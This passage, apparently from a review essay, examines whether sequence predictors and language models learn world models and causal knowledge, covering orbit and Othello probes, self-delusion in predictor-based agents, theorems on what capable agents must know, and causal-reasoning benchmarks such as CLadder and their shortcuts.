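Here G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no one could work out that mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the training data. The masses stay the same within a system, so the network then had to account only for the change in distance.

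The predictions were poor. To find the law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. With the oracle's predictions, it gave Newton's law every time. The formula was still wrong for a new network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion. Three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also mostly did badly at filling in 440 forces from 10 examples, though the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces.

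Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, however messy the numbers, so the five strange formulas are better evidence that the predictions follow no simple law than that the network contains five laws.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. The first problem was tokenization, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token. Before training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those of distant ones, so it has to learn the layout of space from the data. Liu and colleagues found that it had done so only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's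 representations of its tokens had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. These distortions make it hard to calculate distance, which gravity depends on.

Using fewer intervals gives a better map but less precise predictions. In a simpler test with movement in one dimension, the error of the map (1 − R²) was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. An equally good map with twice as many intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data.

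The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up as the network's predictions become its next inputs, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted better than the networks with tokens at every amount of data they tried.

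Even so, the network had not learned Newton's law. With the last 100 positions as input, its activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less exactly (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough for a Newtonian calculation. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

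The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions does not have a long enough stretch of orbit to fit an ellipse.

The network with the longer input made more accurate forecasts, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the better predictor would therefore mean choosing Kepler's solution over Newton's. The difference would matter if the orbit were disturbed. If a push made a planet in a circular orbit 10% faster, its new orbit would be an ellipse that took it up to 53% farther from the sun. A network that calculates forces could follow the new orbit from any two positions after the push, while one that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would use some from the old orbit until it had 100 new ones. Liu and colleagues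 speculate that a network must know the mechanism to handle very unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

Liu and colleagues' result also depends on their design choices. They limited the input to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, and all their planets orbited a sun of the same mass. If the suns had different masses, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions would show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its sun pulls on it. Liu and colleagues also only read the forces with linear probes. They did not edit them or test whether the network could use them in a new task, which is where Vafa and colleagues' network had failed.

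### What a failed probe proves

The inductive bias probe tests how a network generalises after further training, and a network can do badly at this even if it has learned a lot about the system. Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello. Their transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, training on 20 million games had not helped. Yet when they trained both networks further to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the one already trained to predict moves was right 96% of the time, and the other 75%. It must have learned something useful about the board that the two scores did not reflect.

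The network may have learned less than the full board. Positions with different discs but the same legal moves got more similar labels than positions with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the board, the boards it got wrong often still had exactly the right legal moves. Next-token training rewards a network for the right moves and does not penalize other errors about the board at that step. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar codes. That network also had an accurate map, and the grouping made it more reliable because confusing two such intersections does not lead to an illegal turn.

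A failed probe is thus evidence only against the claim that the network has a certain variable in a certain form and relies on it in a certain task. The evidence is stronger if the same test succeeds with a system that does have the knowledge, as it did with Vafa and colleagues' oracle, and if researchers have also looked for the variable in other forms. Even when the information is available, a network may not use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 models made mistakes in an artificial space even when the prompt contained strong hints about its layout.

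It matters little to a passenger whether a taxi went wrong because its map was bad or because it lost its place on a good one, but the distinction is crucial for deciding whether a network can learn the streets by predicting turns.

### A state without the rule for changing it

A network that tracks a system's state may still not have learned how one state leads to the next. In the Othello experiments, the researchers altered the network's representation of the board and checked which moves the network then treated as legal. They did not check whether a further move would flip the right discs in that altered representation.

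A transformer has less need for such a rule than an ordinary game program, which updates its board after every move. The transformer receives the whole list of moves each time, so it can compute the twentieth position from the first twenty moves without using the nineteenth position. Nanda and colleagues point out that it could not update the board once per move anyway, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. But they found that its activations record which discs the latest move flipped, which is part of the information an update would require.

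Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a faithful world model in a way that separates the two abilities. Different states of the world must always have different internal codes. The learned rule must also turn the code for the current state and an action into the code for the state that really follows:

f̂(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}

Here z is the code, a the action and f̂ the learned rule. To show that the second condition can fail alone, they built a model of a pole on a moving cart with an exact record of the state but a noisy rule. Probes could still read the state perfectly, but the model's forecasts several steps ahead and its control of the cart got worse.

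Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, three systems that learn to predict the results of actions in simulated environments. Some versions that received only images earned high rewards even though their forecasts were wrong after a few steps. TD-MPC2 also has components that estimate future rewards and choose actions. When they removed these components and planned with the learned rule alone, the image-based versions did far worse at swinging up a pendulum and controlling the cart, because the components had been compensating for a bad rule. Next-token predictors usually have no such components, so they may not fail in the same way.

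Beckmann and colleagues came closest to checking the rule in a next-token predictor when they tested the taxi networks. They inserted the code for an intersection into the random-walk network, gave it a turn, and looked at which intersection's code grew most. For 77% of streets, this was the correct next intersection. They also trained linear probes to predict from each network's activity where each legal turn would lead. At intersections not used to train the probes, the probes were right 89% of the time for the random-walk network and 24% for the shortest-path network, although both networks had chosen a legal next turn almost every time.

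## What happens when a predictor acts

Anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by carrying out the actions it predicts. A network trained on taxi routes can drive a taxi this way, and one trained on a grandmaster's games can play chess. The network's own choices then become part of the sequence it predicts from, although during training every choice came from someone else. This causes trouble when the person making those choices knew something the network does not.

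### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the box with the prize. Let Θ be the box with the prize and A the box the expert opens. The records show A and what was inside it, but not Θ.

A perfect predictor of these records gives each box a one-half chance of being opened. Once it sees that the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty:

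P(prize | A = 1) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, A = 1) · P(θ | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

This is correct, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

When the predictor chooses the box itself, it has no information about the prize, so it picks at random, say box 1. The choice enters the sequence just as the expert's did, and the predictor again assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being in the chosen box. It would have done the same for box 2, although the true chance is one half. The model is treating its own action as evidence of where the prize is, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

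The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, using the do-operator. Choosing box 1 then leaves the probabilities for Θ as they were:

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, A = 1) · P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The hidden location of the prize is a confounder, like severity in the hospital example. As usual, the records do not show which calculation is right, because they would look the same if a host waited for the player to choose and then put the prize in that box. In that case, the player would be certain to win.

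Seeing the results of its actions does not always correct a predictor. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, in which the best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the predictor pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any other lever, should fall to a third of what they were. But a predictor that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert pulls a lever six times as often when it is the best one. The odds therefore double after a loss.

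In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, the predictor settled on a wrong lever. In one of these, it pulled that lever 19 times and won only five rounds. When the predictor treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

In a conversation, a language model's own words are its actions, and the user's words are its observations. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who name an author usually know who it was, so the name is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model therefore continues as if Maxwell had written it. If its answer ends up on the web, later models may train on it as though a person had checked it.

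### When self-delusion disappears

A larger network or more records of the same kind would not help, because the predictor in the box game is already perfect. But the problem does not arise in every case:

- **The expert had no hidden information.** If the records include everything the expert relied on, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same predictions.
- **The observations reveal what was hidden.** If the records include croaking from the frog's box, the predictor can work out where the prize is before it chooses. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical tasks to be close to this case.
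- **The training treats actions differently.** In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own, which may be different. The expert, who can see the hidden information, reveals what he would have done in that situation. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, while the model's own action goes into the sequence. The model thus learns that its actions say nothing about the hidden information.

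Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who can respond to the model's own actions. Recordings are not enough. If the model opens box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened. A recording of another game in which the expert opened box 2 does not help, because the prize was somewhere else in that game. Ortega and colleagues left training from recordings alone as an open problem.

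### Expecting a weaker player to finish the game

Even when nothing about the environment is hidden, the records may not include how good the players were. Douglas and colleagues showed that this causes a second problem, which they call predictor-policy incoherence.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A game that starts with a heart wins half of the time, whatever the player does next, and any other game loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Half of their games start with a diamond, and a quarter of those win, so wins that start with a diamond make up one-eighth of all games. The other half start with a heart, and half of those win, so wins that start with a heart make up a quarter of all games. Therefore, one-third of the winning games start with a diamond and two-thirds start with a heart.

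A common way to get good play from such a model is to have it continue a game labelled as a win. It then starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, although diamonds are better. This happens because random players usually lose after starting with a diamond. The model would win after a diamond, because every winning game that starts with one continues with two more diamonds. It therefore wins two-thirds of its games, when it could win all of them by always starting with a diamond.

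Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. A third of its games are now wins that started with a diamond, and another third are wins that started with a heart, so the next version starts with a diamond half of the time. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond, so the share of games that start with one rises to two-thirds, then four-fifths, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining converges to the best possible play in any game with finitely many states, actions and rounds, provided the first version gives every action some chance.

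Retraining a model on its own actions also removes self-delusion, because the records then include its failures. Douglas and colleagues tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings were the same in every game, while the other five varied and only the expert knew them. A small transformer trained on the expert's games greatly overestimated its chance of having opened the lock. Training it on its own games, labelled with their actual results, reduced the researchers' measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. But its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had learned little about how to open the lock.

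In tic-tac-toe, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when moving first against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. These are toy games, and Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models for later work.

### What an agent must know to survive changes in the world

An agent with such flaws will do badly at some tasks. Several researchers have asked what an agent must know if it does well.

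Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, considered an agent that makes a single decision and receives a score. They assume the following:

- The decision affects the score but not the world that determines it. Diagnosing a patient fits this description, whereas driving a car does not.
- The best decision depends on how the variables in the world are distributed.
- The agent faces local interventions on every variable, including those it cannot see, and random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to 1 or adding 5.
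- The agent knows which intervention has taken place, and its average score is always within some margin δ of the best possible.

They proved that, for almost all such decision problems, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of every variable that affects the score. The model is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. They also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough for good decisions after these interventions.

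The proof works by finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. In the hospital example, 70% of patients would recover if everyone got the drug, and the agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether a patient recovers. We tell the agent that, with probability q, someone made sure the patient got the drug, and that otherwise someone prevented the recovery. The chance of recovery is then 0.7q, so the best agent switches from predicting no recovery to predicting recovery when q passes 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. An observer can calculate the 70% from that switching point. An agent that relied on the 58% in the hospital's records would switch at 86%, and would make the worse prediction whenever q was between 71% and 86%.

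An agent that decides well after every intervention is already close to answering interventional queries, so we would expect its decisions to contain some causal information. More surprisingly, one kind of decision reveals the relations among all the variables that affect the score, including hidden ones.

The theorem does not show that any training method will produce such an agent. If the training data and the learner's assumptions leave the causal model undetermined, the theorem implies that no method can guarantee such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding robustness does not help in that case.

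### What an agent must know to reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world fixed and varies the agent's goals. It assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The chance of each result of an action depends only on the current state and does not change over time. The agent sees the whole state and does not act randomly.

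A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then taking an action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can give the agent goals and see its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

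|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A good agent picks the more likely one, so we can vary k and find where its choice changes. If it changes at about 50, the door opens about half the time. We can learn this from the agent's first action for each k, without watching the door.

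For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error bound for an agent with no failures is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. With a failure rate of one half, it is √(0.5/50) = 0.10. An agent that reaches only half the best possible success rate on such long goals must therefore contain an estimate between 0.4 and 0.6. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a probability of 0.01 and no failures, it is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's choices may not show that the event can happen.

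Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Who escapes these theorems

The 2025 theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to bring about the desired state. It makes the same choice whether two actions work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that even optimal choices of this kind do not let us bound any particular transition probability. Longer goals do, because they let us compare a probability with a number we choose.

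The theorem also leaves open what causes what within a single state. Suppose pressing a button makes a bell ring and a lamp light up at the same moment. The bell may trigger the lamp, or the reverse. The transition probabilities are the same either way, so an agent that can only press the button can reach all its goals without knowing which triggers which. It would need that knowledge if someone disconnected the bell. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the world takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world.

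Neither theorem covers a model that only predicts. Richens and Everitt's theorem counts prediction as a decision, so a predictor that stayed accurate after every local intervention would have to contain a causal model. But next-token training tests accuracy on only one distribution, such as the hospital's records under the doctors' existing rule. The 2025 theorem requires an agent that pursues goals. A user can give a language model a goal in a prompt, but the theorem applies only if the model succeeds at a wide range of goals.

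A predictor may still learn transition probabilities directly from its data if the data show the whole state and every action is fairly common in every state. The theorems do not cover this case.

### Weaker assumptions

Real agents often act randomly, see only part of their surroundings and fail badly at some tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to partly observed worlds and to agents that act randomly, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Such agents must therefore still learn about their environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents which carry out intents expressed in language must have partial world models, covering only the states and actions that matter for those intents. Partial models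 probably describe a language model that uses tools more realistically.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a set of "selection theorems", results that derive what an agent must contain from how well it performs. They require good performance only on average over a set of tasks. Each task comes down to a bet between two outcomes. If the likelier outcome has probability ½ + m, and the agent bets on the other one with probability w, then the share of the best possible success rate that it gives up is

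δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

For an outcome with an 80% chance, m is 0.3 and δ is 0.75w, so an agent that gives up 5% can bet wrongly at most 6.7% of the time. If the outcome has a 51% chance, the agent can bet wrongly every time and still give up less than 5%. An agent with good average performance must therefore know which outcome is likelier when the difference in their chances is large, but not when it is small.

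When the agent sees the whole state, bets like those about the door again reveal the approximate transition probabilities. When it sees only part of the state, simple bets are not enough, because an agent makes the same choice whether an outcome has a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi therefore lets it choose between the outcome and lotteries with various known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no mistakes, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. Nayebi also proved that such agents need memory. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, and the odds are clear in both cases, an agent that cannot tell them apart will lose too often.

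These results are about causes only if choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside. The box game shows what can go wrong when this assumption fails. Even when it holds, the transition probabilities can be used to answer interventional queries but not, in general, counterfactual ones, for the same reason that no trial could distinguish the two coin-flip worlds.

These theorems all show that an agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent plans with it or could state it if asked.

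### Learning from the results of one's own actions

Companies train current language models with reinforcement learning as well as on recordings. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. In the box game, a model trained this way would find a frog half of the time, so its experience would not support the certainty it got from the expert's records. If it assigned the drug at the hospital by coin toss and saw the outcomes, it would be running a randomised trial.

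Tools provide similar evidence without further training. A model that guesses the name of a function and runs the code gets an error message if it guessed wrong. The message is evidence because it comes from outside the model, unlike the guess. Ortega and colleagues state the general rule that an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

The benefit depends on how accurate the feedback is. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings of a model's answers may work partly by reducing self-delusion, but a rater who doesn't know who wrote the paper won't know to penalise the wrong answer "Maxwell". Learning from results also covers only the kinds of action the model has tried, so practice at fixing code gives it no evidence about what a drug does.

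*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's earlier mistakes reduce its later accuracy. Models were given a list of words, each with a number, and had to keep a running total as more words came in. The researchers then replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected.

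The prompt contained all the numbers, so nothing about this task was hidden. The best explanation may be closer to Douglas and colleagues' second problem. In ordinary text, a page with many errors probably has a careless author, who will make more. Sinha and colleagues similarly suspect that the effect comes from next-token training.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers earlier in a conversation reduced the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Wrong suggestions from the user also misled models, so the effect cannot be due only to models treating their own words as evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers did not solve the problem in small models. Planting errors in the training conversations improved results by 43% to 60% over ordinary reinforcement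 learning, presumably because it gave the models practice at handling mistakes.

The evidence on thinking models is also less clear than Sinha and colleagues' result suggests. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models recover from mistakes two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but less often on the logic test LogiQA2. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that large models were nearly perfect at identifying irrelevant thoughts, but often failed to recover when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own reasoning. In 29 of 30 failures, the model re-examined something but did not detect that it was working on the wrong question.

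### Imagining the next step

Before acting, some language-model agents describe the result they predict for each possible action, score the descriptions and take the action with the highest score. A predicted result is the model's own output, so it is not evidence about the world in the way that a real result is, even though the procedure looks like a direct use of a world model.

In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested whether these predictions help in ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and moves household objects. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model scored four possible actions, each with a short note. Chen and Chen changed only the notes, and used a planning program to find the best action. They also had models play 134 complete games. The figures are percentages of correct decisions, except in the last column, which gives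 the percentage of games won.

| Note on each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Games won by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 81.3 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 90.3 |
| The same simulations, attached to the wrong actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.1 |
| What the model last saw at the place in question | 64.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
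| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 88.8 |

At single decisions, the models chose better when given the true results and worse when given misplaced simulations, so they were clearly using the notes. Their own simulations made no difference. The most important thing to predict was whether an action would work at all. Llama simulated 86% of impossible actions as if they had succeeded. Qwen and Gemma made this mistake much less often, but the impossible actions they caught were mostly ones they had already scored lowest without a simulation.

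In complete games, however, simulation raised Qwen's success rate by nine points, about as much as the true results did, even though Qwen predicted poorly. When it followed a simulation that placed the object it needed somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time. That is still twice the rate at which Qwen found the object on a first visit without simulations, so the guesses had some value. A reminder of what Qwen had already seen, with no prediction, provided two-thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that simulation mainly brings up information the model already has when the model has to choose, which saves it from searching through a long history.

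Gemma's results are less encouraging for this kind of planning. Simulation raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it won 77.6% of games when it took its first choice without scoring alternatives. The study covers one game with predictable rules, three open models of moderate size and one-step simulations, so stronger models or longer plans may give different results.

This doesn't show that the models lack a world model, since Qwen and Gemma chose correctly 85% of the time without any notes, which requires a fair amount of knowledge about what actions do. How much a simulation helps depends on which model wrote it. Qwen's simulations raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points because Qwen had knowledge of the game that Llama lacked, but they did not help Gemma.

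The same test applies to models trained as simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including web pages, command lines and Android phones. The paper cites Richens and colleagues' theorem as proof that general agents need world models. But the theorem implies that a sufficiently capable agent already contains one. A separate simulator will improve such an agent's decisions only if it gets something right that the agent would otherwise get wrong, or makes the agent's own knowledge easier to use.

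## How language models answer interventional and counterfactual questions

Researchers also test causal knowledge more directly, by asking language models questions in words and scoring the answers. Published scores range from chance to nearly perfect, partly because the questions involve four different tasks.

| Task | Sample item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a known cause | Does altitude affect temperature, or does temperature affect altitude? | Altitude affects temperature |
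| Computing an effect from a stated graph | Severity affects who gets a drug and who recovers, and the drug affects recovery. Half of patients are severe. Of these, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Of the others, 90% and 80% do. Would treating everyone raise the recovery rate? | Yes, from 55% to 70% |
| Inferring causes from stated correlations | A and B are independent, but each correlates with C. There are no other variables. Does A cause C? | Yes |
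| Reasoning from a premise that contradicts fact | Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2? | No |

A "causal parrot" could answer the first item from memory. The second requires the back-door adjustment, but the question supplies the causal graph. In the third, the model has to find the graph. If the independences reflect the graph rather than coincidence, the only graph that fits is the one in which A and B both cause C. Other patterns of independence often fit several graphs. For example, if A and B were correlated but became independent once C was held fixed, C might cause both, or it might lie on a path from A to B or from B to A, so "A causes B" would not follow. The fourth item requires the model to set aside something it knows.

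### Early results

Language models did well at recalling causal relations in early tests. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT models could correctly identify which variable was the cause in up to 96% of the pairs in a well-known cause-and-effect dataset.

The models did much worse at computing effects. CLadder, a test that Jin and colleagues released the same year, consists of yes-or-no questions that a program generates from a causal graph, some probabilities and a story. Its ten types of question cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. GPT-3.5 got 52.2% right and GPT-4 got 62.0%, where guessing would get about 50%. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reproduces figures showing that a prompt that guided GPT-4 through the steps of a causal analysis raised its score from 63.0% to 83.4% on observational questions, but only from 62.8% to 67.5% on interventional ones.

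Corr2Cause (2024) tests the third task with more than 200,000 items. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains that a causal claim counts as valid only if the stated correlations rule out every alternative. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid claims it identifies, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best earlier published result was 33.4.

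A fourth early test gave better results. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) described small causal graphs, said that someone had set one variable from outside, and asked which causal relations still held. For example, if someone sets the temperature of a room with a heater, altitude no longer affects it. A model got credit only if it also correctly answered whether the relation held before the intervention. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 93% and 100% on the eight combinations of graph and intervention, and Meta's LLaMA-2 between 16% and 69%. The GPT models did about as well when the intervention broke a real causal relation they had probably memorised as when the variables were random letters. They could therefore work out how an intervention changed the relations they had just read about, at least with two or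 three variables and no arithmetic.

### Old failures that have gone

Reasoning models have since done far better on the same tests. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 on Corr2Cause without special help and 83.8 when the task was split into four stages. On a sample of 100 CLadder questions, *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports scores of 92.2% for o3-mini and 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1.

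*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 got 94.7% right and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%, both with a medium amount of reasoning, while GPT-4 got 71.0%. Long chains of inference also cause little trouble now. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was right 99.9% of the time on chains of up to 11 steps.

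Newer models are also less likely to mistake a correlation for an effect. *CausalT5k* (2026) includes 1,360 cases in which a correlation suggests a causal claim that is wrong. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim in 17.3% of these cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. However, the right answer was always "no", so a model that rejected every causal claim would have scored perfectly.

A related test suggests that models can be too cautious. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), models judged whether 100 counterfactual claims were valid, invalid or conditional on something unstated. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time and rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Some of this caution may be reasonable, since even a perfect trial cannot always settle a counterfactual question.

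### Shortcuts in CLadder

Clarke and colleagues dispute that the high CLadder scores show causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, including question length, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether words such as "increase" or "not" appeared. It got 87% of the questions right without access to the causal graph.

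It could do this because the program that writes the questions leaves patterns in them. Most questions about average treatment effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease", even when it includes seven probabilities. The questions about collider bias are even easier. A collider is a variable with two causes, and selecting cases by its value can make those causes correlate even if neither affects the other. In CLadder's collider questions, neither cause ever affects the other, so the answer depends only on whether the question is worded with "affect" or "not affect".

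Companies could have trained their models on CLadder, since many copies are public. Clarke and colleagues trained four small open models, which had scored between 52% and 64%, on CLadder questions with answers. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 questions and above 94% after 16,000. The researchers conclude that leading models most likely score high because they learned patterns in such questions during training.

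Their detailed results make this less convincing. The table compares the forest with GPT-5.5, in percentages of correct answers.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Which variables to adjust for | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
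| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

The scores suggest that GPT-5.5 did not rely on the forest's shortcuts, which should have helped it most where they work best. It did worse than the forest on effects on the treated and on collider bias, and far better on counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the forest was no better than chance. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% of the collider questions right, although their wording alone is enough to answer them. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. The model had the same training with and without reasoning, so exposure to CLadder cannot fully explain the gain, although reasoning might make it easier for the model to apply a pattern it has learned.

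The small models' success shows that there is more to learn from CLadder's examples than the forest picked up. They may have learned subtler shortcuts, or they may have learned how to do the calculations, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network did from worked answers. Their scores alone do not show which.

Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and causal graph that a causal analysis needs, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The questions are therefore a poor test of whether a model uses the graph. Models may often be able to guess the graph from the remaining text, since the probabilities in a question indicate which variables matter.

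When they removed some or all of the probabilities, accuracy fell much further, to between 61% and 71%, so the models were using the numbers. Clarke and colleagues say accuracy should have fallen to 50%, because the questions no longer had a calculable answer. But a model that has to answer yes or no can guess from the story, and in CLadder's easier set the direction of an effect is usually the same each time a story appears. Guessing when the numbers are missing doesn't show that a model can't do the calculation when it has them.

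The most worrying result is that small changes in wording can make GPT-5.2 answer incorrectly. It answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time. These trials appear to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Reasoning raised its score on questions of this type from 75% to 99%, so a reasoning model may be less sensitive to wording, but the researchers did not report testing this.

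### Memorised answers and familiar stories

A model could also have memorised the questions themselves, but Clarke and colleagues' data count against this for CLadder. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on the new questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on four sets that had been public for years. One of those sets replaces ordinary nouns with nonsense words, and another has stories that contradict common sense. GPT-5.5 did equally well on both, so it did not need familiar stories to answer correctly.

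Memorisation is a more serious problem for tests that ask models to reconstruct well-known causal graphs. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano, when asked to list the links in Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease, did so almost perfectly. For a network called Property, the model named 25 variables, but only two were among the network's actual 27, and for a third network it returned an empty list. Getting Asia right in a test of causal discovery would therefore be weak evidence that GPT-5-nano can discover causes.

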